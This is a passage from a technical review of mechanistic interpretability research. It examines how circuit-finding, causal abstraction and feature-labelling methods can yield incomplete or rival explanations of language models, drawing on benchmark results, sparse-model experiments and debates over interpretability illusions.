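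A circuit can fail the equivalence test because of a trivial difference. The test counts how often the circuit outperforms the model, not by how much, so a circuit that was very slightly worse on every input would fail. Passing doesn't prove much either, because it only means that the data did not reveal a difference, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their equivalence and independence tests miss real ones. In a more lenient test, they found that the two GPT-2 circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90 per cent of the model's connections, so the circuits clearly contain important parts of the computation even though they fall short of the ideal.

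The damage caused by removing a circuit may be a poor basis for judging it. When connections were removed by replacing their activations with ones from similar sentences, removing only the indirect-object or greater-than circuit did more harm than removing every connection in the model. This did not happen when the activations were set to zero.

### A common benchmark

If every study chooses its own ablation and metric, nobody can tell whether a new method for finding circuits is better than an old one. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) introduced a shared test, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which covers four tasks and five models. One part tests whether methods can find the components and connections that matter for a task, and the other tests whether they can find where a model represents a particular variable, such as the intermediate sum in the adder described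 earlier.

The best methods for finding circuits either estimated each component's contribution to the output or trained a mask that switches components off. The best method for locating variables used labelled examples to learn a rotation of the activations that aligns the variable with a few coordinates. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than plain neurons.

Researchers later competed on the benchmark in a shared task. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that circuit finding improved when participants combined several methods or filtered out components whose contributions were unstable. Methods for locating variables did substantially better when they could transform the activations in more complicated ways than rotating them.

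The benchmark scores circuit-finding methods by how faithful their circuits are over a range of sizes. It makes comparisons fairer, but it does not show whether any circuit is complete. A method could score well even if its circuits failed when damaged in the same way as the indirect-object circuit, which did fail.

### Training a model to have small circuits

Circuits in ordinary models may be hard to complete because these models spread each computation over too many connections. To prevent this, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained models at OpenAI in which each neuron has only a few connections. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. They started with all the weights and gradually reduced the share they kept, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

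The models learn to predict Python code. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each. For each task, they trained a mask to find the smallest circuit that could reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86 per cent. Their circuits consist of single neurons and single entries in the lists that the model reads and writes, not whole attention heads.

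Gao and colleagues also used a stronger ablation than Wang and colleagues. Both replaced activations outside the circuit with averages. For the indirect-object circuit, Wang and colleagues took the averages from sentences that also called for a name, so the parts outside the circuit could still signal that a name was needed. Gao and colleagues averaged over all kinds of training data, so their circuit has to compute much more of what the task requires.

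One circuit decides whether to close a piece of quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. It has 12 nodes and nine connections, and works as follows:

1. In the first layer, an MLP neuron becomes positive at an opening quotation mark of either kind.
2. A second neuron in that layer becomes positive at a double mark and negative at a single one.
3. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key. Its query at the final position is always positive, so it attends to the opening mark and not to the text in between.
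4. The head copies the second neuron's signal to the final position, where a positive value favours a double mark and a negative value a single one.

The quotation circuit performs its task almost perfectly with everything else ablated. Across the tasks, removing the circuits from otherwise intact models severely damaged performance. The parts of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this task uses nine of them, so even here a description of the circuit doesn't cover everything its parts do.

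Another circuit determines whether the model closes one square bracket or two at the end of a list. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far and closes two brackets if the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that a very long nested list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. Both the complete model and ordinary models of similar ability made this mistake. This is better evidence of understanding than a faithfulness score, because the prediction concerned inputs outside the original test. But this circuit is less self-contained than the first. The parts included in the simplified description have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit's other parts have another 1,217.

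Circuits in the sparse models were on average about 16 times smaller than circuits that performed equally well in an ordinary (dense) model with a similar overall loss. However, Gao and colleagues fully interpreted only a few. They chose three tasks because they looked simple, and studied each by hand for about a day. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), large parts of the models' computation remain uninterpreted. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reported that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models can be explained individually, which is not true of dense models.

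Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. At a given size, a sparser model has smaller circuits but is worse at predicting text. Making a model larger without adding nonzero weights makes its circuits smaller and its predictions better, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think models trained this way are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

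### Bridges to an existing model

Gao and colleagues therefore also tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They train the sparse model together with "bridges", small networks that translate the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back before every attention and MLP stage. They also train hybrids, which start in one model and switch to the other through a bridge, to match the dense model's predictions. If this worked perfectly, people could study the sparse model as a readable replacement for the dense one.

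In a four-layer sparse model, the researchers found a feature that records whether the text opened with a single or double quotation mark. They changed its value from double to single and used a bridge to translate the change into the dense model's activations. The dense model's probability of closing with a single quotation mark rose steeply. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

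The experiments show that the two models share some information in a translatable form. They don't show that the dense model processes this information through the same few connections, which would have to be true for the circuit to explain the dense model.

### Converting lost performance into training compute

It is hard to judge how much worse a model performs when a human-readable substitute replaces part of it. Suppose a model's loss rises from 2.00 to 2.12 when a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions replace one layer's activations. If setting those activations to zero raises the loss to 8, the loss recovered is (8 − 2.12) / (8 − 2), or 98 per cent, which sounds like a nearly complete explanation.

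Language models improve slowly with more training, however, so a small difference in loss can represent a great deal of computing power. Their loss roughly follows a curve of the form

*L*(*c*) = *E* + *A* · *c*^(−*b*)

where *c* is the training compute, *E* is the loss that no amount of training would remove, and *A* and *b* are constants. Researchers can measure the loss with the autoencoder in place and read off how much compute would have produced a model that good. In this example, if *E* is 1 and *b* is 0.05, dividing the compute by ten multiplies the remaining loss of 1 by 10^0.05, or about 1.12. The model with 98 per cent of its loss recovered is then only as good as one trained with a tenth of the compute.

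OpenAI researchers reported a result of similar size in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). When they ran GPT-4 on the reconstructions of an autoencoder with 16 million features, it performed about as well as a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's compute. Paulo and Belrose made a similar comparison in 2025 between their rewritten Pythia and earlier stages of its training. Their percentages are not strictly comparable with OpenAI's, because a model stopped partway through training is usually worse than one whose training was planned for that amount of compute.

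The conversion measures how much the missing part contributes to the model's performance, not how much of the computation anyone has explained. The autoencoder reconstructed activations at only one point in GPT-4, and most of its features had no tested explanation, so the GPT-4 figure does not mean that researchers understood 10 per cent of the model.

### How many connections a prediction needs

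Another way to estimate the gap is to measure how much of a model is needed to reproduce its output on ordinary text, without choosing a task first. Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues did this for ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (2026). They treated each model as a graph whose connections are each head's contributions from one position to another, each MLP's output at each position, and the parts of the residual stream that pass through unchanged. For a text of 100 tokens, a model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer has about 5 million such connections.

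Their program starts at the final prediction and works backwards. At each step, it adds the available connection that makes the largest relative contribution to the point it feeds into. When it reaches a chosen number of connections, it sets all the others to zero and compares the result with the full model's output:

distance = ½ Σ |*P*(*w*) − *P̂*(*w*)|

Here *P*(*w*) is the probability the full model gives to token *w*, and *P̂*(*w*) is the probability from the selected connections. A distance of 0 means the two distributions are identical, and 1 means they have no overlap.

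About 0.1 per cent of the connections were enough to recover the model's most likely next token, and 1 per cent recovered 40 to 60 per cent of the probability. Going further required about ten times as many connections, each of which added little. The small core was mostly in the early layers, while the additional connections were mostly in later layers and increasingly belonged to attention heads. Recovering the prediction tended to take more connections when the text left the model more uncertain or the next word was rarer.

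Kervadec and colleagues chose connections by the size of their contributions, without testing each one's effect, so a better search might find smaller sets. Setting connections to zero can also give later layers inputs unlike any they normally receive, although removing attention connections more gently gave similar results.

A core of 0.1 per cent can also still be complex. In the example with 100 tokens, it would contain about 5,000 connections. Roughly a fifth of the connections in the reported cores were MLP outputs. At that rate, this core would include about 1,000 of the graph's roughly 3,200 MLP computations, each involving thousands of neurons that the method does not examine.

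GPT-2 gives the right name in the indirect-object task an average probability of only 49 per cent. The circuit scores are based on the logit difference between the two names, which ignores nearly all of the remaining probability. Kervadec and colleagues warn that such simplified measures can favour degenerate circuits, which get the chosen comparison right but miss most of what the model predicts.

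## Can a wrong explanation pass the tests?

An explanation with a perfect score may still be wrong if a contradictory explanation would score just as well. Causal scrubbing can't distinguish hypotheses that differ only in steps they don't specify, and a transcoder can reproduce a layer's outputs through steps the layer doesn't use. Researchers need a network small enough to check every candidate explanation to find out how often contradictory explanations score equally well.

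### Every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, did this with networks that compute simple logic functions. Their main example is XOR, which takes two inputs of 0 or 1 and returns 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Here are two ways to compute it:

(*a* OR *b*) AND NOT (*a* AND *b*)

(*a* AND NOT *b*) OR (*b* AND NOT *a*)

The formulas always give the same answer but have different intermediate results, so they are different claims about what happens inside a network.

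The XOR network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits by running every possible subset of the network on its own, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. Then they tried to label each neuron in these circuits with a logic gate that fitted both its activations and the labels of the neurons feeding into it.

Several labels can often fit the same neuron. Suppose a neuron's activation is *a* + *b*, which is 0, 1 or 2. The neuron computes OR if 1 and 2 both count as "true", and AND if only 2 does. The 85 circuits had 45,543 consistent interpretations in total, an average of about 536 each.

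The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and using interchange interventions to look for it in the network. They tried only two algorithms for XOR. Both matched the network perfectly, and there were 159 ways to assign their variables to neurons that gave a perfect match.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches between algorithm and network rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the trained networks had exactly one such match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one either.

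These tests were easier to pass than some that researchers use on language models. XOR has only four inputs (apart from the random noise added in training), so a wrong circuit has few chances to fail. When a network had to compute several functions at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four functions. The circuit search also checked only the outputs. Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion, which compares the circuit and the model after disabling the same parts in both, might have ruled out some of the 85 circuits.

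Méloux and colleagues also found the problem beyond logic functions, in a larger network they trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Their search found 3,209 circuits in its last few layers alone that reproduced those layers' output. Nobody can run such a search on a language model, so we don't know how many rival explanations a typical circuit has there.

Having several explanations may be harmless if each predicts what the user needs to know. Physicists use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. Having several explanations is a bigger problem for someone who wants to edit a network, because she would change different neurons depending on which circuit she thought was correct.

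### Matching any algorithm to any network

Interchange interventions have another source of freedom. Before swapping activations, researchers may apply a reversible change of coordinates, which they usually restrict to a rotation. They do so because they assume that models store each piece of information along particular directions, an idea known as the linear representation hypothesis. The definition of causal abstraction does not require this restriction. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without it, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task, provided that:

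- One could list the possible inputs one by one, as one could list all finite texts.
- No layer loses information, so two different inputs never produce the same activations.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activations that would lead to it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give each of the algorithm's variables its own, with at least one to spare in every layer.
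- The network gives the right answer on every input.

Most of these conditions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random weights almost certainly lose no information, if one ignores rounding. The condition on outputs can fail in theory but seems to hold for real language models.

The proof builds the change of coordinates layer by layer. Since a layer's activations identify the input, a complicated enough map can calculate any of the algorithm's variables from them. The map puts the variable in one coordinate and stores everything else in the spare ones.

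This makes a false hypothesis pass. Suppose the network that adds three numbers starts with *a* + *b*, but a researcher claims it starts with *b* + *c*. For the input (1, 3, 5), her map produces a coordinate containing 8 and a record of the input. She replaces the 8 with 11, the value of *b* + *c* for (4, 5, 6). Her hypothesis predicts an output of 1 + 11 = 12.

No real input combines the value 11 with a record of (1, 3, 5), so the map can turn this combination back into any activations not already assigned to another combination, including ones that make the network output 12. The prediction then comes true only because the map was built to produce that output.

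The theorem proves that such a map exists, but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained small reversible networks to act as maps, and tested them on the task of naming the indirect object. Their algorithm had one intermediate variable, recording whether the person giving the object was the first or the second one named. The largest model, with 410 million parameters, began to succeed at the task only after about 3,000 training steps. With a flexible enough map, the model's interchange intervention accuracy was nearly perfect throughout training and even before it, when the weights were random. When the map was a rotation, accuracy came close to perfect only in the fully trained model.

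Flexible maps can also erase an apparent finding. In a small network that compares two pairs of inputs, rotations matched the expected algorithm well in the early layers but much worse in the third, which seemed to show where the network keeps its intermediate results. With flexible maps, this difference between layers disappeared. One of the three algorithms tested on this network still scored only about 50 per cent with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited size of their maps, so some false matches may be hard to find in practice.

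### Restricting the map

The simplest remedy is to allow only rotations. This works as long as the model stores the relevant information along directions, but Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that networks store some information in other ways, which rotations would miss. Even rotations may have learned part of the task themselves, since their interchange intervention accuracy was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy on the task.

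Another option is to penalise complicated maps. Researchers had the same debate about probes, small models trained to predict a variable from activations, and never agreed on how to weigh accuracy against complexity. The issue affects current benchmarks too, since some of the improvement that complicated maps brought in the BlackboxNLP shared task may have come from the maps themselves.

Testing on new inputs is more promising. The map's accuracy was low when the test sentences contained names that were not in its training data, which suggests it had memorised facts about particular names. But some new inputs do not expose a wrong map. In the network that compares pairs, flexible maps scored over 80 per cent on fresh random inputs even though the network was untrained. A researcher should therefore also fit the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the model. If it scores about as well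 there, the score is little evidence of what the model has learned.

### A patch that works through a dormant pathway

A rotation can mislead in a different way, even when it generalises. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how with interventions that swap activations along a single direction. Suppose a part of the model has two activations. The first records whether Mary or John comes first in the sentence, but later layers ignore it. The second would affect the answer, but it is 0 for both kinds of sentence. The activations are then

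Mary first: (1, 0)  John first: (−1, 0)

This part of the model plays no role in the answer. Swapping only the first activation has no effect because later layers don't use it, and swapping only the second has none because it is 0 in both cases.

Now suppose a researcher swaps along the diagonal direction **v** = (1, 1)/√2. She measures how far each sentence's activations extend along **v**, and adds the difference to the sentence she is changing:

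(−1, 0) + (1/√2 + 1/√2) **v** = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second activation is now 1, and the answer changes. Swapping in the opposite direction gives (0, −1), which pushes the answer the other way. The researcher has used a difference that doesn't normally affect the answer to switch on a normally dormant pathway, but the model behaves as if she had found where it stores the order of the names.

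A wrong explanation of an MLP can pass a test partly because many dimensions of the MLP's activations don't affect its output. In GPT-2 small, this is true of at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions, because the matrix at the end of each MLP produces only 768 outputs. Makelov and colleagues trained a direction in one MLP to carry the order of the names in the indirect-object task, although earlier work had found that this MLP contributes very little to the task. Swapping activations along the direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by an average of 47 per cent. The reduction was only 13.5 per cent after they removed the part of the direction that doesn't affect the MLP's output. Swapping all the MLP's activations slightly increased the preference.

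A direction in the residual stream held up much better. Swapping along it reduced the preference by 141 per cent on average, so the model usually favoured the wrong name. The reduction was still 128 per cent after removing the part of the direction that the main name-copying heads ignore. The same training procedure can therefore find real features as well as misleading ones. Makelov and colleagues recommend using it on the residual stream, which all information at a position must pass through, and checking more than the direction's effect on the output.

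They found the same pattern when they made GPT-2 XL say the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. This may explain why researchers can sometimes change a fact by editing a part of a model that doesn't seem to store it.

### Is it an illusion?

Some developers of these interventions disputed the word "illusion". In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), they argue that such directions reflect how a network represents information. Activations vary with the inputs, and there is no reason to expect that variation to be confined to the dimensions that later layers use.

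They support this with a toy network from the original paper. For input *x*, the network has hidden values (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is twice the second value plus the third. Makelov and colleagues consider the third value the true carrier of *x* and the diagonal between the first two an illusion. When the input is 1, swapping in the value for *x* = 5 along either direction gives an output of 5. Wu and colleagues then apply the test for illusions to the third value. When they remove the part of its direction that doesn't affect the output, the swap gives only 1.8, so the true carrier would fail the test too.

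However, they get 1.8 only because the remaining direction is shorter than 1. Makelov and colleagues define their swaps for directions of length 1, and rescaling the remaining direction to that length makes the output 5 again. But this is also true of the supposedly illusory direction, since the output depends on only one combination of the hidden values. The toy network can't settle the question. Makelov and colleagues themselves say that its labels are artificial, because a rotation of the hidden values would exchange the two directions.

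The GPT-2 results are also disputed. Swapping along the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a failure to find anything. They point out that if the probability of the right name fell from 0.505 to 0.5025, the measure would show a reduction of about 50 per cent even though the answer stayed the same. Makelov and colleagues had argued in the original paper that models often combine several contributions, so three parts with this much influence would be enough to change the answer. Wu and colleagues also object that each direction in the Eiffel Tower experiment was trained on a single pair of facts, so it only has to produce one particular answer and probably wouldn't work for other facts.

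The best evidence for calling the MLP direction an illusion is that Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and still found a direction that changed the model's behaviour, with an even stronger effect than before. A direction that exists whatever the weights are can show how to control the model, but not what the MLP learned. Wu and colleagues could still call it a real property of the network, so the disagreement is partly about whether an explanation should cover everything a network could be made to do or only what it does on ordinary inputs.

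### Two accounts of group multiplication

So far, researchers have constructed most of the rival explanations to test their methods. But in one case, two teams in good faith published conflicting accounts of the same kind of network, and both accounts passed peer review.

The networks learned to multiply in a group, which is a set of operations that one can combine and undo. The six ways of rearranging three cards form a group, and so do the numbers in modular addition. Each network receives two operations, *a* and *b*, and must output the single operation *c* that has the same effect as performing both.

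Chughtai and colleagues (2023) claimed that networks do this with matrices. Mathematicians can represent each operation *g* by a matrix ρ(*g*), chosen so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the operations. In this account, the network multiplies the matrices for *a* and *b*, and gives each possible answer *c* the score

trace(ρ(*a*) ρ(*b*) ρ(*c*)⁻¹)

where the trace is the sum of the entries on the diagonal. For the right answer, the product is the identity matrix, which has the highest possible trace. In modular addition, the matrices can be rotations, and the formula then reduces to the cosines that Nanda and others had found. Chughtai and colleagues identified these matrices in the weights and outputs of trained networks, and used ablations to check their account.

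Stander and colleagues (2024) studied networks that had learned to combine rearrangements of five or six objects, and claimed to find a different algorithm. According to them, the neurons sort rearrangements into sets called cosets, such as the set of all rearrangements that move the first object to third place. The network can narrow down the answer by combining many facts about which cosets *a* and *b* belong to. The researchers also traced this algorithm in the weights and tested it with interventions.

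The same weights can support both accounts. A rearrangement can be represented as a matrix whose entry in row 3, column 1 is 1 if the first card moves to third place and 0 otherwise. A neuron that tracks this entry is both reading part of a matrix and detecting a coset, and ablating it would damage the network's performance under either account. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that an intervention can show that a part matters without showing what it does. The paper recommends stating the exact operation that a part supposedly performs, and predicting which later quantities should and should not change after an intervention.

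A third paper, by Wilson Wu and colleagues (2025), combined ideas from both accounts into a more complete description, and tested that description by using it to prove how accurate the networks are. According to *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026), this work showed that both earlier accounts were partly right, but could not be compared because their experimental methods differed. Each team had therefore described part of the mechanism and presented it as the algorithm, unlike in the XOR network, where the competing explanations were each complete.

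### Auditing interpretability claims

Reviewers had found each paper credible, and the problem became clear only when someone put the two accounts into a common framework. Lan and colleagues use this case to argue that peer review is not enough if people are to rely on interpretability in medicine or other areas where mistakes are dangerous. They propose an online platform that would record which experiments and assumptions each published claim depends on, and where researchers could add replications, failed attempts and criticisms at any time. Good practices from the platform would gradually become guidelines for professional auditors.

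Some of the guidelines they suggest would catch mistakes like those above. One is to run every method on a random model and check that it does worse there. Flexible maps fail this check, and so does the search for a direction in GPT-2's MLP. Other guidelines are to test explanations on held-out data, use several sets of prompts, and report results for randomly chosen examples as well as favourable ones.

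*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* is a position paper and doesn't include a trial of the system it proposes. The group-multiplication case only partly supports the proposal. With a shared record of methods, researchers might have noticed earlier that the two accounts were not comparable, but reconciling them took new research into the networks. Lan and colleagues also warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour. An auditor could report which tests an explanation has passed and which rivals it has been compared with, but unless the network is tiny, she could not certify that no other explanation would pass the same tests.

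## If every part is readable, is the whole understood?

Suppose every feature in a network has a label, no other label fits, and replacing any single feature with a simulation based on its label leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. An auditor may still be unable to predict what the network will do. The labels do not determine what the features do together, and an account that she checked on short prompts may not hold over a long text.

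The toy neuron that recognises Michael Jordan computes ReLU(*m* + *j* − 1), so it is active only when both names are present. Without the −1, either name would activate it. The input labels "first name is Michael" and "surname is Jordan" are correct in both cases, so someone who knows only the labels can't tell how the neuron combines them.

Labels can also leave out what a feature affects. In the May edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of preliminary results, researchers asked a model for the colour of grass and found two similar active features. Both were most active on text about green and directly promoted words for green. Suppressing the first changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the second did nothing. The second feature fed into features for writing colours as hexadecimal codes. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green, suppressing this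 feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

The researchers then collected ten groups of three to five such lookalikes. In each group only one feature changed the answer, and they asked Claude Opus 4.7 to find it. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5, Opus scored 0.446 from the usual descriptions. Its score improved to 0.355 when it also saw which later features each candidate was connected to. The connections contain information that the descriptions lack, but adding them was still far from enough to predict the effects reliably.

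### How many interactions there are

Two parts interact if their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. If no parts interacted, a researcher could study *n* features in *n* separate experiments. Otherwise she also has to consider

pairs: *n*(*n* − 1)/2  triples: *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6  groups of any size: 2*ⁿ*

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku with a dictionary of 10 million features. These features form about 50 trillion pairs and 1.7 × 10²⁰ triples.

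Most of these features are never active together. Haiku's largest cross-layer transcoder averaged 235 active features per token, which gives 27,495 pairs and about 2.1 million triples. But attention also lets a feature at one position interact with features at every earlier position. A text of 1,000 tokens has 500,500 pairs of positions, including each position paired with itself. With 235 active features at each position, a single attention head could combine features in about 28 billion ways. Nobody can check these one by one, so whether the whole can be understood depends largely on how many of them matter.

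### AND, OR and addition

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways parts of a circuit can combine. The table gives the result for two parts, A and B.

| Parts present | AND | OR | Addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Only A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Only B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most methods for finding circuits start with the intact model and remove one connection at a time, which corresponds to moving down from the first row. Removing A lowers the result for AND from 1 to 0 and for addition from 2 to 1, but leaves the result for OR at 1. Testing each removal separately would therefore make both A and B look useless for OR, although removing both lowers the result to 0. A method that permanently discards A before testing B will keep B, because B is now necessary. If it tested B first, it would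 keep A instead, so the circuit it finds depends on the order of the tests.

Researchers can also run the model on an altered input, so that every part carries the wrong information, and restore the original activations one connection at a time. Restoring either part of an OR then has a visible effect, but restoring only one part of an AND has none. Chen and colleagues combine both procedures. They classify a connection as AND if it matters only when removed, as OR if it matters only when restored, and as additive if it matters in both cases.

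To check this classification, they removed one or two connections at a time from GPT-2 small as it performed the indirect-object task. The results matched the table. Removing a second connection did little further damage to an AND, removing only one barely affected an OR, and the damage to additive combinations grew with each removal. The OR connections came almost entirely from parts with the same function, as expected of backups, while AND usually joined parts with different functions.

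The combined procedure also made the search more stable. When one method searched repeatedly for circuits with 5,000 connections, two searches disagreed on about 510 fewer connections on average. Removing the new circuits damaged performance more than removing the old ones did. But the new circuits were no more faithful, because a circuit needs only one branch of an OR to reproduce the model's output.

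The classification can mislabel additive connections as AND or OR if one of the two procedures keeps many more connections than the other. None of its three types allows for a part whose removal raises the result, though Chen and colleagues claim that any circuit is a combination of the three. The indirect-object circuit has such parts, because some of its heads lower the correct name's score.

### Self-repair

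Both branches of an OR are always at work. Sometimes a later part of a model changes what it does only after researchers remove an earlier part, an effect they call self-repair.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023) observed this in a Google DeepMind model with 7 billion parameters as it recalled facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured each layer's direct effect, meaning how much its own output raises the score of the word the model chooses. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output from another prompt. In their examples, the direct effect of a later attention layer rose greatly, which partly made up for the loss. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the chosen word's score, lowered it less. The model had not been trained with parts randomly switched off, which could have prepared it for such damage.

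Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked at single attention heads on ordinary text. They define

self-repair = change in the right word's score − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the right word's score. When researchers replace the head's output with one from an unrelated text, this direct effect falls to about zero, but the score falls by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

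Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in models of several sizes and families, mainly in later layers. It was usually incomplete, and for the same head, its extent varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens the rest of the model overcompensated, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

Part of this effect comes from simple rescaling. Before a model calculates its final scores, it divides the residual stream by a factor *S* that depends on the stream's size. Removing a head often shrinks the stream, so the model divides by a smaller factor, *S′*, and everything that remains counts for more. For a head in the last layer with nothing else after it:

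change in score = (*S*/*S′* − 1) × original score + (*S*/*S′*) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original score is 10, the head contributed 0.5 and *S*/*S′* is 1.02. The score then changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31, so rescaling alone has repaired 0.19 of the lost 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling may account for 30 per cent of the self-repair they measured.

Self-repair can also make substitution tests misleading. A poor replacement for one part can pass because later parts of the network compensate for its errors, then fail once researchers replace those later parts too.

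### Interference

Features in superposition interact even when they have nothing to do with each other, because their directions overlap. If a later part of the model reads feature *i* by measuring how far the activations extend along its direction, it gets

reading = *aᵢ* + Σ *aⱼ* cos θ*ᵢⱼ*

where *aᵢ* is the feature's own activation, the sum runs over all other features, and θ*ᵢⱼ* is the angle between two directions. Suppose feature *i* is inactive, but five unrelated features have an activation of 1 and each overlaps with it by 0.1. The reading is 0.5. If the later part ignores readings below 0.3, any one of the five features would have no effect on it, but all five together do. No label for a single feature would mention this.

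Interference does not always affect behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues found a regular pattern of interference among the directions that represent how many characters Haiku has produced in a line. Because the model packs 150 counts into about six dimensions, directions for similar counts overlap, those for more distant counts point partly away from each other, and those for still more distant counts overlap again. Attention heads that use the counts therefore give slightly raised scores to wrong positions, but converting scores into attention weights suppresses the lower ones. One has to understand this conversion to know that the interference is harmless here.

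### Are interactions sparse in practice?

The number of possible interactions would matter much less if only a few had a noticeable effect, and some evidence suggests that only a few do. Chen and colleagues found that additive combinations contributed far more to the output than AND or OR did. In McGrath and colleagues' examples, removing an attention layer left nearly all later attention layers unchanged, apart from the one that compensated. Kervadec and colleagues recovered a model's most likely next token from about 0.1 per cent of its connections.

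Attention may be sparse too. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) presents methods for isolating the low-dimensional features through which attention heads pass information to each other. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) describes a head's computation as a weighted sum over pairs of features at different positions, and turns important pairs into readable rules. For example, a rule can express the induction pattern described earlier. Such a rule explains how features interact, which a list of labelled features does not.

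But most of this evidence concerns one prompt or one narrow task at a time. Rushing and Nanda traced some self-repair to a small set of MLP neurons, but the set changed from prompt to prompt. The number of AND and OR connections that Chen and colleagues found also depended heavily on the search method. If each prompt involves only a few interactions, researchers have a good chance of explaining that prompt, but the list of interactions for the whole model could still be very long.

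### What frozen attention leaves out

In a long text, many of the important interactions are between positions. The attribution graphs described earlier freeze the attention patterns, so they don't show why a head attended to a particular token. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that this makes the graphs useless for many prompts. For example, Haiku continues "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", but the original graph showed only that it did so because it attended to the earlier "Sally".

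To explain the choice, Kamath and colleagues use sparse autoencoders to write the residual stream at both positions as a sum of features. A head's attention score then splits into one term for each pair of features:

score = Σ*ᵢ* Σ*ⱼ* *qᵢ* *kⱼ* (*vᵢ*ᵀ *W* *vⱼ*) + terms for biases and reconstruction errors

Here *qᵢ* is the activation of feature *i* at the position the head attends from, *kⱼ* is the activation of feature *j* at the position it might attend to, *vᵢ* and *vⱼ* are the features' directions, and the matrix *W* combines the head's query and key weights. Researchers can sort the terms by size and read the largest.

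For "Sally", the important heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Kamath and colleagues suppressed the feature for an aunt's or uncle's name on "Sally", but only where those heads calculate their attention scores. Haiku then produced generic aunts' names instead. This required intervening on 3 to 10 per cent of all heads. Fewer than half as many were enough when the attention of the remaining heads was frozen, probably because those heads could no longer compensate.

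In another case, Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Some attention heads attend to "banana" when the colour fits, and others when it doesn't. Kamath and colleagues had expected the model to work out the right colour and compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this. The features that these heads read from "banana" differ somewhat between the two prompts, but not in a way that explains the answers. The answer depends on how the colour and fruit features combine. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the heads' queries changed it from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also help to distinguish the correct sum 18 + 5 = 23 from the incorrect 18 + 6 = 23.

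A head may have other roles on other prompts, so Kamath and colleagues label heads only for the prompt they are studying. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) has since introduced a tool for investigating single heads, modelled on the displays researchers use for features.

The method also has to identify which heads carried the information, which is difficult because information can pass through chains of heads. If each layer has 10 heads and information can also skip a layer, there are 11⁵ = 161,051 routes across five layers. Kamath and colleagues therefore place features at every layer, so that each connection crosses only one. However, the effects of MLPs in the graph are then no longer linear, and an explanation may apply only to the exact prompt. They rejected two alternatives because reconstruction errors built up from layer to layer until error terms dominated the graph.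 Even with their chosen method, error terms can hide important steps. In a multiple-choice question, they could show that heads attend to an option marked by a "correct answer" feature, but they could not fully show how Haiku worked out which option was correct.

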